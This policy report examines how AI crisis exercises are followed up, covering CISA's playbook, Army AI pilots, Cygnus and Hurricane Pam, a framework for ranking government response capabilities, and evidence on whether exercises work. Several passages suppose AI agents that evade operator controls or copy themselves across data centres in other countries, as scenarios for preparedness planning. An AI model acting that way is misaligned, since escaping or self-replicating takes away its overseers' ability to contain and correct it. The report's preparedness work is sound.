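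The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do after receiving it. This helps with one of the readiness questions, because a developer that finds a stolen copy of its model can see whom to tell and what to expect. The playbook doesn't require the developer to tell anyone, and it gives CISA no new powers.

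CISA credits the participants with shaping the playbook. They probably did, but checking how much would require the draft from before the second exercise. A playbook already fitted CISA's AI roadmap and its 2024 priorities for working with companies, and the first exercise was partly meant to help develop it. Without the exercises, CISA would probably have published something similar, but with less advice from the companies that were supposed to use it.

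It is hard to find out who has used the playbook. The press release quotes people at five companies, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, welcoming its publication, but none of them describes handling an incident with it. A company that used the playbook to report an incident would have little reason to announce it. CISA could publish a yearly count of reports without naming the companies.

There is more reason to doubt that anyone is maintaining the playbook. CISA promised a "living document" with regular updates. The unit responsible, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, relied on contractors for much of its daily work, and when a contract lapsed in July 2025 it went from more than 100 of them to 10, a source told Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the agency had lost roughly a third of its staff since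 the start of 2025, though its acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reported that the administration also proposed cutting the division that manages relations with outside organisations to 62 positions. This doesn't prove that the playbook is out of date, but its contact procedure would be of little use if the people who answer have left.

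Newer guidance may also be replacing the playbook. Later in 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents, and include notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces them to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and a NIST workshop in May, and doesn't mention the playbook. A developer whose model had copied itself would probably find these practices more useful than the playbook. So some of the follow-up to an exercise can fall out of use because a better document has replaced it, which is good if companies know which one to follow.

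### The Army's exercises and what it bought

The US Army has held two AI exercises with technology executives at the Pentagon, both closer to procurement than to emergency planning. In the first, on 16 September 2025, the Army presented classified scenarios and asked companies how they would solve problems such as soldiers having little or no network connection.

The Army announced the result, Project ARIA, 170 days later, on 5 March 2026. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes three teams. One is automating parts of the Army's budget process, another is building a "model armory" that supplies AI tools to units in the field, and the third is using AI to predict which spare parts a depot in Alabama will need.

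The teams' existence is well documented, but the evidence for their results comes mainly from the official in charge, David Fitzgerald, who was quoted in Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). He said that closing old business systems had already saved several million dollars, and that closing 33 more and merging another 12 would save close to $100 million in fiscal 2026 and about $70 million in 2027. Most of these savings were forecasts. They also come from shutting down outdated databases, which the Army could have done without AI or an exercise, though the project may have prompted it to act sooner.

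The second exercise, on 27 April 2026, lasted half a day and brought in 14 cybersecurity executives. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks continuously, faster than human defenders could respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 items for improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army intended to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

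That window, counted from the exercise, ran from 27 May to 26 July. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that the Army's principal cyber adviser, whose office had hosted the event, identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three project areas. The first was Project Griffin, which is meant to produce AI agents that detect and respond to intruders on Army networks. In August, officials were still explaining to companies what they needed. By 12 October they had received more than 100 submissions, cut them to ten and were about to announce two winners, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported, six months after the exercise, that the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology.

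So Griffin missed the window, unless the Army meant to start counting when it signed a contract. A deadline should specify when the clock starts so that people can tell whether the owner met it. Six months from a discussion to a funded pilot is still fast for a large army. The pilot has a $2.6 million budget and a named project manager, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. In the table's terms, the Army has an owner and a budget, but no retest yet. A retest would mean running the April scenario again with the new agents on a copy of a real network.

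How much the exercise contributed is less clear. AFCEA says the exercise led to the wider programme that includes Griffin, while DefenseScoop describes the exercises as part of that programme. If the programme came first, the exercise was a stage in a purchase the Army had already decided to make.

Army Cyber Command was buying AI before either exercise. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported that in August 2025 its commander at the time described about a dozen AI projects, including a monitoring system called Panoptic Junction that was starting a 12-month pilot. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from the command itself, attributes two newer tools to a department-wide AI strategy of January 2026 and doesn't mention the exercises. A separate task force began building AI agents for cyber work in April 2026, the month of the second exercise. The Army would therefore almost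 certainly have acquired AI agents for network defence anyway, though the exercise may have affected which ones it chose and how soon.

The Army followed up relatively quickly, partly because the hosts had money to spend and the companies attending wanted contracts. Amazon Web Services attended the April exercise and later won a share of the pilot. The competition, which drew over 100 submissions, gives some protection against companies steering the Army towards their own products. But no company makes money from settling which agency can declare an AI emergency, so someone inside government has to keep pressing for gaps like that to be closed.

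### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

British officials rehearsed a pandemic less than four years before COVID-19 and wrote down much of what went wrong. Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from ministries, the devolved governments, the health service, prisons and local emergency forums. The scenario put them in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill hundreds of thousands.

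The official report concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, including one about social care. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local officials doubted that the homes could cope.

The follow-up began well, as the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows. In February 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, considered the findings. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was responsible for acting on them and had access to the top of government.

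Then the government began to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that work, according to the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The board did not meet for about a year. By June 2020, several months into the pandemic, the government had completed work on eight of the 22 lessons.

The unfinished work included social care, and in March and April 2020 hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a test for the virus. The board had done better on legal powers. It had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, and Parliament passed the Act within days in March 2020. This follow-up worked because officials already had a finished text when they needed one.

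Completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations. Cygnus began when the virus had already spread through the population, so it couldn't test whether Britain could stop an outbreak early by tracing contacts or closing borders. Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had used the coronavirus MERS and raised the issues of quarantine and contact tracing. But the national strategy, which dated from 2011, remained a plan for influenza, and the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the strategy failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms.

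These were separate failures. Managing the action list better would have helped care homes, and choosing a wider range of scenarios would have given testing and tracing more attention. An institution that only counts completed actions would notice only the first failure.

Secrecy made both easier to ignore. The government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy. Until then, care-home operators and most members of Parliament had not seen its lessons, so they could not ask what had been done about them. Some material in such reports is sensitive, but publishing a list of actions with owners and dates would rarely help an enemy.

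### Hurricane Pam

In the American case, the gap between exercise and disaster was even shorter. In July 2004 about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow category 3 hurricane pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. The planners expected it to drive more than a million people from their homes and kill over 60,000. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

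The event combined a simulation with a drafting session, so participants left with sections of a plan rather than a list of planning needs. A contractor combined the sections into an incomplete draft by January 2005, and the organisers intended to fill the gaps in further workshops.

A Senate committee found in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) that FEMA postponed follow-up work because it could not find about $15,000 for participants' travel. Workshops on transport and other unfinished subjects did not take place until the summer of 2005, the last of them days before Katrina arrived.

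The failure to evacuate people without cars shows that a gap can be recognised, written into a plan and assigned to an owner, yet still remain open. Planners knew that about 100,000 residents of New Orleans had no transport of their own. Pam dealt mainly with what would happen after the storm, and left evacuation beforehand to the state and the city. In April 2005 a new state emergency plan made Louisiana's transport department responsible for arranging vehicles. But the department's secretary, Johnny Bradberry, told the Senate investigators that it had done nothing about the task. He had never thought it belonged with his department. A written acceptance with a date for the first bus contract might have revealed that disagreement by May.

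Rescuers did use Pam's idea of taking people from rooftops to nearby high ground and collecting them from there, and medical teams used its plan for staging areas. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report, recognised these benefits but found that officials had only partly implemented the lessons.

The evacuation by car also succeeded, with more than a million people leaving the region, but the Pam exercise deserves limited credit for it. Two months after the exercise, Hurricane Ivan had caused enormous traffic jams, and Louisiana rewrote its plan for turning both sides of the motorways into outbound lanes. A real emergency can force officials to make changes that would remain recommendations after an exercise, because thousands of voters have experienced the problem.

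Pam might not have prevented the disaster even if FEMA had paid the travel bill, since the levees would still have failed and the city would still have needed buses, drivers and somewhere to take people. But the bill was tiny compared with what was at stake, and nobody with the authority to pay it treated the unfinished plan as urgent.

### Lessons that keep coming back

Researchers who compare after-action reports find the same problems in many of them. In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) examined reports on American disasters, interviewed experienced responders, and found that confused leadership, failed communications, weak planning and shortages of resources recurred. In Britain, Pollock (2013) reviewed 32 inquiries into emergencies since 1986 for the government's Emergency Planning College and found that they repeatedly identified similar failures in how organisations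 worked together.

In a structured review of reports on public health emergencies in 2012, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger found common problems and proposed using them to set the objectives of later exercises, according to a summary in ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program Topic Collection* (2026), a guide from the US health department. A hospital planning an exercise could easily add a retest by looking up what went wrong in the last three emergencies and making one of those problems the first inject.

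The same category of problem can recur in after-action reports even when agencies acted on earlier findings. "Communication" can cover incompatible radios in one report and contradictory press statements in another. An agency may also have fixed its radios after a small flood, and a larger flood may then have overwhelmed the new system. Report writers also learn what these reports normally contain, so they may look for familiar faults. Counting categories doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

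Organisers can help by recording gaps more precisely. A finding such as "Improve communication with AI developers" could appear in every after-action report for a decade, and each time an official could point to some improvement. If organisers instead write that the duty officer could not reach the developer's security team within an hour, and the same finding appears after the next exercise, it is clear that nobody fixed the problem.

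### Ranking gaps across many scenarios

A government that fixes gaps one exercise at a time may spend its money on whichever scenario it rehearsed last. Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework, published in August 2026, to avoid this. They take a library of scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They then ask what a government would need to be able to do in each.

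One method defines a response capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing (the function) a model's deployment (the target). This shared format makes different proposals comparable. A rater judges each capability in each scenario on five criteria, giving reasons before scores. The first three criteria are yes-or-no gates, and the last two use three-point scales.

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Answer |
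|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no; after a no, the rest stays blank |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
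| Externalities (X) | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |

Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

A small matrix with invented ratings shows how this works. In the first scenario, a criminal runs a stolen model on one rented account (S = 1). In the second, a highly capable model copies itself across data centres in many countries (S = 3). In the third, someone posts a model for download and criminals use it to attack hospitals (S = 1). Each cell gives A, D, N, E and X in that order.

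| Capability | Stolen model | Self-copying model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a lead agency | yes, yes, no, 2, 1 | yes, no, yes, 2, 1 | yes, yes, no, 2, 1 |
| Cut off the servers | yes, yes, yes, 3, 1 | yes, no, yes, 3, 3 | yes, yes, no, 1, 2 |
| Warn hospitals | no | yes, yes, no, 2, 1 | yes, yes, yes, 2, 1 |

Cutting off the servers is decisive against the thief because it means closing one account. It has severe externalities against the self-copying model, because closing whole data centres would hurt millions of uninvolved customers. It achieves almost nothing against the downloaded model, since the criminals can run another copy elsewhere. Warning the hospitals about the stolen model is unnecessary because nobody has used it against them, so that cell stops at the first gate.

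A government then chooses a rule that reflects what it values and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies that rule. Mengesha and colleagues give five possible rules.

| Rule | Condition | Lead agency | Cut off servers | Warn hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A yes, E at least 2, X at most 2 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X at most 2 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
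| Do-no-harm | E at least 2, X = 1 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Load-bearing | N yes, E at least 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst-case | N yes, E at least 2, S = 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |

A cautious government would set up the lead agency first, because it helps in every scenario and does little harm. A government that wanted whatever could stop a crisis would start with cutting off the servers. The last two rules ignore externalities, so they count cutting off the servers in the second scenario despite the severe damage. A minister who used either rule would need to check the X column before approving any measure.

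The D column shows what has to be ready beforehand. The government could improvise in six of the eight cells where a capability applies, and both exceptions are in the self-copying scenario. It should therefore prepare for that scenario, even if ordinary theft is more likely.

The pilot produced a similar pattern on a larger scale. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios and containing a model's deployment in 32%. Governments also looked least able to improvise when AI was out of control. In those scenarios, 62% of needs required advance preparation, compared with 36% in cyberattack scenarios, where existing agencies could do more.

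In the N column, Mengesha and colleagues rate as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities as necessary in some loss-of-control scenarios. They argue that a government with only some of these might effectively have none. This follows from how they define "necessary", but it may understate partial success, such as when a government isolates its hospitals and power stations but can't stop the model.

These results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios (29 in one part of the paper) would mean filling 1,820 cells, with up to five judgements in each. The team tried using language models as raters to save time, but says someone must first check them against experts. Since no government has contained a self-copying model, ratings of what would work are informed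 guesses. The scenarios also count equally, so adding five more about cyberattacks would push cyber defences up the ranking without any new evidence.

The framework ranks what to have ready but leaves others to set the threshold for using it. It also assumes a generically competent government, so each country has to check what it already has. Exercises could help with that check. If raters believe a government could improvise a shutdown within a day, a functional exercise can test whether it would take longer.

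Someone must also be responsible for acting on the results. In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found that it had not named a body to work out what AI crises would require across departments. They suggest two inexpensive first steps: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with laboratories, vendors and foreign regulators already exist. New laws make this more pressing, because the agencies that receive companies' incident reports must be able to act on them. The EU's duty to report serious AI incidents took effect in August 2026, California has required reports since January of that year, and New York's law applies from January 2027.

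### What $60,000 pays for

Follow-up costs little compared with most government programmes, but event budgets often leave it out. In an unusually clear example, AI Safety Asia published a request for $60,000 to run a session on AI crises at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for administration.

The money was to pay for a 55-minute discussion with senior officials and experts, two or three private follow-up calls with interested governments, and a memo of two to four pages within ten working days. The organisers also set an unusually specific, measurable goal of three or four proposals that governments or institutions were helping to design, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker.

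But the budget has no separate line for follow-up. Suppose a third of the staff money, $10,000, was for work after the session. At $500 a day, that buys 20 days. If the calls and memo take four days, the remaining 16 give each of four proposals four days, enough to write a short plan and arrange a meeting but not to get a procedure approved by several ministries. If the event runs over budget, the follow-up days are the easiest to cut because the speakers' flights are already booked.

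The session took place on 17 February. AI Safety Asia (2026) described the discussion in detail in a press release on 2 March, but mentioned no calls, memo or proposals. That omission is not evidence that the follow-up failed, because the memo was private and not due until the day after the release, and work with governments often stays confidential. The organisation later helped run the Geneva and Dalian exercises that summer. It had proposed a further meeting as one of the next steps, but neither exercise is known to have resulted from the February calls.

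According to the proposal, about $100,000 would also allow AI Safety Asia to support a reception for the new international report on AI safety. The reception was held at the Canadian High Commission the day after the session. Its organisers expected it to strengthen follow-up by bringing more Asian officials together, and it may have done so. But it is also easier to raise money for another event with a venue, a date and famous guests than for a month of follow-up phone calls.

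A funder could budget separately for follow-up and withhold part of the grant until the memo has gone out and each proposal has an owner. Similarly, a government running an exercise could schedule the retest and pay for everyone's travel to it before the first session begins.

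## Whether exercises measurably improve preparedness

A retest shows whether one institution has closed one gap. Establishing whether exercises in general improve preparedness is harder, because researchers would have to compare institutions that held an exercise with similar ones that did not. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI. Emergency medicine has a much larger literature on exercises, with good evidence that participants learn something and weaker evidence that they respond better afterwards.

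### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Evaluators often use a model by the American management professor Donald Kirkpatrick that divides the effects of training into reactions, learning, behaviour and results. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) used it to study hospital staff. The table applies the four categories to the copied-model example.

| Level | What it measures | Evidence in the copied-model example |
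|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants found the exercise useful | An official rates the day 5 out of 5 |
| Learning | What they know or can do | A month later, she can name the lead agency without looking it up |
| Behaviour | What they do differently at work | She gets a night-time number at the cloud company and keeps it up to date |
| Results | What changes for the institution or the public | The agency shuts down a real copy in hours instead of days |

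Reviewers usually count a revised emergency plan as a result, although it may not lead to a better response. There is also a large gap between learning and behaviour, because people can do well in a simulation and then do nothing differently at work. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a category called "applied learning" for performance scored during the exercise.

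The strength of a study's evidence depends on its level, but also on whether the researchers had a comparison group and whether anyone other than the participants measured the outcome. A knowledge test with a control group may be more trustworthy than a doctor's recollection of how an exercise helped her in a real emergency, even though the recollection is at a higher level.

### What participants learn

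An exercise can raise participants' confidence without measurably improving their knowledge. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-hour exercise for 18 trainee emergency doctors in the United States. Confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, while scores on a knowledge test went from 63% to 64%. Everyone who answered the second survey called the exercise an effective educational tool, so an organiser who had asked only for the trainees' opinions and confidence would have reported a clear success. However, 22 trainees answered before the exercise and only 13 afterwards, so the test may have missed a small gain in knowledge.

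Other studies do find gains in knowledge. In 2017, Skryabina and co-authors reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises, about three-quarters of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants generally knew more about plans and procedures, felt more confident and better understood their own and their partners' roles. Only a few of the studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency.

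The largest measured effect comes from nursing. *Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom's taxonomy* (2026) combined 18 controlled studies, eight of them randomised, and found an average effect of 1.12 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, that would move an average nurse to about the 87th percentile. But only three of the programmes were tabletop exercises, and 14 of the studies involved nursing students. The result is good evidence that people can learn disaster nursing, but it is little evidence of whether a tabletop exercise is the best way to teach it.

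A ministry deciding whether to pay for an exercise needs to know how much more it achieves than something cheaper, such as a briefing. A few studies have made this comparison. *Training Nurses for Disasters* (2025) describes one in which 40 nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or a traditional workshop. Both groups improved, but the simulation group remembered more and had better practical skills. In a study cited in *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (2026), lectures improved preparedness, and lectures combined with tabletop exercises improved it more. The greater improvement in the second study may have come from the extra teaching time rather than the exercise itself.

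*Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) found that improvements often lasted up to six months. It reviewed 17 observational studies, six of which followed participants over time. However, the review rated the risk of bias as high or very high overall, and many participants never came back for the later test. In one study only 14 of 42 did, and those who return may be the ones who remember most.

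The same review describes a hospital that held weekly "disaster huddles" averaging seven minutes. Over 26 weeks, staff carried out more of the critical actions but didn't get faster. The huddles took about three hours in total, less than the half-day exercise for Philadelphia. A cybersecurity agency could copy this format by having whoever is on duty work through one short AI inject each week.

Mahdi and co-authors (2023) reviewed 29 papers on disaster exercises and found that questionnaires and rating scales were among the most common ways to evaluate the exercises. They write that there is "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool for improving planning and response, but also call for more rigorous evaluation. The studies they reviewed support that call more strongly than they support such certainty about the benefits of exercises.

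### Performance when someone else keeps score

Researchers can score what participants do instead of relying on their opinions. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) compared hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher on objective measures than those with fewer.

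Hospitals that exercise often may also have better emergency managers, who would have raised the scores anyway. Agboola and colleagues found that performance was not related to a hospital's size, teaching status, years of preparedness experience or the number of recent trainings its staff had attended. These findings make some other explanations less likely, but they can't rule out the possibility that better managers explain the higher scores. The scores also came from another tabletop exercise, so the experienced hospitals may only have become good at tabletop exercises.

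An unannounced drill is a better test of what people do at work. In *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019), actors walked into 41 New York clinics and described symptoms of influenza or measles. Observers timed how long staff took to identify a possible infection and isolate the patient. A few people at each clinic knew about the drill, but the front-desk staff did not.

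Across 50 drills, the typical patient waited two minutes for a mask or a referral to the medical team, but about one in six waited more than ten. Afterwards, roughly 95% of participants who answered a survey agreed the drill had made them better prepared. Yet the 13 clinic networks that took part more than once showed no significant improvement in speed or quality.

This doesn't show that the drills failed. When a network took part again, the organisers preferred to send the actor to a different clinic, so the lessons had to spread between clinics to affect the result. The researchers had also planned for enough networks to detect an improvement of five minutes per round, but the typical network took only five minutes to begin with, so it could not have improved by that much unless staff responded instantly. The study does show that drills can receive almost universal approval without producing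 a measurable improvement.

Across all the clinics, the share of patients who received a mask from the first person they met rose from 47% in the first round to 75% in the third. The change in scenarios probably explains part of this rise, because the third round had proportionally more influenza cases and staff were more likely to give those patients a mask.

### Manchester, two months after the exercise

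The most informative study of a real emergency followed the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and sent 116 to hospital. Two months earlier, health staff in the region had held two exercises. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff distributed and treated 187 simulated casualties in real time.

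Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six of the 86 had attended a recent exercise and 50 had not.

Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among those who had not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups rated their own performance almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94, and about nine in ten in each group said their role had been clear.

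Follow-up interviews with 21 responders were much more favourable. Planners had been developing a new system for telling each hospital in advance how many casualties it would receive, so ambulance controllers didn't need to ring round asking for space. One interviewee said managers used the plan that night only because Socrates had given them confidence in it. A doctor said they had learned from the exercise to keep operating theatres free for patients with head injuries. Others described fixing problems with blood supplies before the attack and moving patients through the hospital in one direction.

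The similar ratings may hide some of this benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises worked alongside colleagues who knew what to do, and their hospitals were using the same distribution plan. If an exercise improves the whole institution, comparing individuals inside it will understate the effect, so researchers need to compare institutions.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The findings are specific and credible, but they rest on the responders' own accounts. Ambulance records or treatment times would have been objective, and the researchers could have compared them with those from hospitals that had not held exercises. People who believed the exercise had helped may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

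The study gives only limited support to tabletop exercises. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Eight people had attended both and are counted in both figures. But Elsa was mainly for commanders, and most respondents had worked directly on the response, so the survey may have missed many of the people Elsa helped most.

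Timing may have mattered too. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes before finding her action card and falling into "training mode". She wasn't sure she would have done the same six months after the exercise. Organisers of AI exercises can't expect an emergency to follow so soon.

### Changes that institutions report

Reports of exercises often don't show that anyone changed anything as a result. Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, found 22 papers on exercises in which medical staff responded to mass casualties. Thirteen (59%) reported actions the institution had taken or intended to take, such as colour-coded clothing to identify people's roles, and the other nine reported none. Ledbury and colleagues concluded that many organisers had treated the exercise as the goal.

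The 59% figure combines completed actions with intentions, and some papers didn't specify the actions, so it doesn't show how often exercises change institutions. Exercises that reach a journal are also probably larger and better organised than most. Unpublished exercises may have led institutions to change several plans, or none. Only two of the 22 papers described tabletop exercises, and none of the 22 was a randomised trial.

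Prashanth and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises for people who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies measured reactions, ten measured learning and eight scored performance during the exercise. Two reported changed behaviour and three reported results. The only randomised trial involved 83 student paramedics and did not follow them into their jobs.

The evidence for changed behaviour and results came from only three studies, including the one on Manchester. That study is a poor example of what tabletop exercises achieve, because most of the respondents who had taken part in an exercise had attended Socrates. Another, by Cicero and colleagues, followed hospitals for two years after an exercise about a school bus crash and measured their preparedness for treating children. That measurement is close to what an organiser of AI exercises would want to know,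 but the study was descriptive, so it can't separate the effect of the exercise from other changes during those years.

### What researchers have measured in AI

The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, have collected more data on participants than most. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Cambridge centre that helped develop the game, says that participants complete surveys before and after playing and that academic publications will follow "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also described the participant evaluations as forthcoming. As of early December 2026, Lara Mani and her colleagues do not appear to have published their evaluation.

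If participants find AI risks more plausible after four hours of play, the game has raised awareness as intended, but their institutions may be no better prepared. A government would learn more from testing whether players could answer the four readiness questions.

CPA UK works with parliaments across the Commonwealth. Its report *Artificial Intelligence in Security Workshop* (2025) covers three days of talks and discussion in London for 30 parliamentarians, who rated their understanding of seven subjects from 1 to 5 before and after. Average ratings rose by between 53% and 78%, depending on the subject, with an average rise of 65%. For example, a 65% rise would take a rating from 2.4 to about 4.

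The workshop had no comparison group or knowledge test, so the ratings show only that participants thought they had learned a lot. Its more ambitious aim was for members to scrutinise AI and security more effectively in their parliaments. Researchers could easily check this because parliaments publish their proceedings. They could count the AI questions and amendments from these 30 members in the year before and the year after the workshop, and do the same for colleagues on the same committees who did not attend.

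Cyber exercises offer more detailed measurements. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) studied 76 people in 23 teams, mostly students in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams handled simulated cyberattacks on a web platform that recorded their actions and e-mails. Their tasks included investigating suspicious connections, advising users and drafting a public statement.

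The researchers classified each task by the kind of thinking it required, from remembering a fact to creating a document, and compared this with the most demanding kind in the team's e-mails about the task. Each one-step increase in mismatch, on a three-point scale, reduced the odds of completing the task by about a third. But the mismatch and the kind of thinking together explained only about 4% of the variation in success.

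A statistical model that used the text of the e-mails and the activity logs did better. Given one completed task and one uncompleted task, it scored the completed one higher about 80% of the time. Facilitators might eventually use such a model to notice a struggling team during an exercise. But the study can't show that exercises make teams better at handling real attacks, because it measured success only inside the exercise.

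None of these studies measures whether an AI exercise changed an institution. The Vancouver organisers measured attitudes, and the Dalian organisers measured participants' concern and understanding as the crisis unfolded. The histories of CISA's playbook and the Army's purchases describe institutions but have no comparison group.

The table sorts the main evidence by the highest level it reaches.

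| Evidence | Highest level | Comparison group | How researchers measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sena and colleagues, 18 trainee doctors | Learning | None | Knowledge test and self-ratings |
| Disaster nursing meta-analysis, 18 studies | Learning | In every study; eight randomised | Various measures of knowledge, skills and attitudes |
| Baxter and colleagues, 17 studies | Applied learning | No randomised trials | Tests, observation and self-ratings |
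| Agboola and colleagues, hospitals | Applied learning | Hospitals with fewer exercises | Scores in another exercise |
| Ali and Williams, 41 clinics | Behaviour | No clinics without drills | Timed observation |
| Mahdi, 29 papers | Mixed | Varied | Often questionnaires |
| Skryabina's 2017 review, 86 studies | A few reach behaviour or results | Varied | Varied |
| Skryabina and colleagues, attack responders | Behaviour and results | Staff who had not exercised | Responders' own accounts |
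| Ledbury and colleagues, 22 papers | Results | No randomised trials | Mostly participants' reports |
| Prashanth and colleagues, 13 studies | Three reach behaviour or results | One randomised trial | Tests, observation and self-ratings |
| CPA UK, 30 parliamentarians | Learning | None | Self-ratings |
| Borchers and colleagues, 23 cyber teams | Applied learning | No teams without an exercise | Activity logs |

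Studies fairly often use objective measures of learning and of performance during an exercise. Fewer use control groups, and random assignment is rare outside the nursing programmes. None of the studies above randomly assigned whole institutions to an exercise and then measured their plans or their response to a real event.

### How far hospital evidence applies to AI

Most of this evidence comes from people rehearsing established procedures. A paramedic can learn rules for deciding which patients to treat first, and an examiner can mark each decision right or wrong. One of the hospital studies used a 32-item checklist to score how well staff put on protective clothing. Officials have no tested procedure to learn for responding to an AI model that has copied itself across several countries. An exercise can get them to compare options, but nobody can yet say with much confidence which option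 is right.

Even a known procedure may not carry over to a slightly different problem. In the New York drills, staff gave a mask to 93% of the patients who seemed to have influenza but only 59% of those with symptoms of measles. One likely reason is that staff associated masks with coughs, while the measles patients described a fever and rash. Each clinic chose one disease for its drill, so differences between clinics may also explain part of the gap. Still, a government that has rehearsed its response to the theft of an AI model may not be ready for a model that copies itself.

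Exercises can also assume too orderly a crisis. *Reframing disaster simulation as a translational systems intervention* (2026) compares two established methods for training medical teams and finds a tension between treating a disaster as a surge of patients that managers can control and treating it as an unstable disruption of the whole system. It also criticises exercises that judge success mainly by whether participants completed their tasks. In an AI exercise, an official could complete every task by making six telephone calls on time and still be unprepared for a crisis in which rogue agents had disabled the telephone network.

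Some hospital evidence applies to AI, because much of the response to an AI event is ordinary administration. Somebody has to receive the report, find the person in charge, contact the company and keep a record. Evaluators can check whether these tasks were done correctly, whatever the model does, and people probably get better at them with practice. Manchester is also comparable because its casualty plan was unfinished when staff tested it, and the exercises helped them turn an unfamiliar plan into one they were willing to use. But the planners could estimate how many patients each hospital could treat, and they had doctors who had treated similar injuries, while no government has comparable experience of containing an uncontrolled AI.

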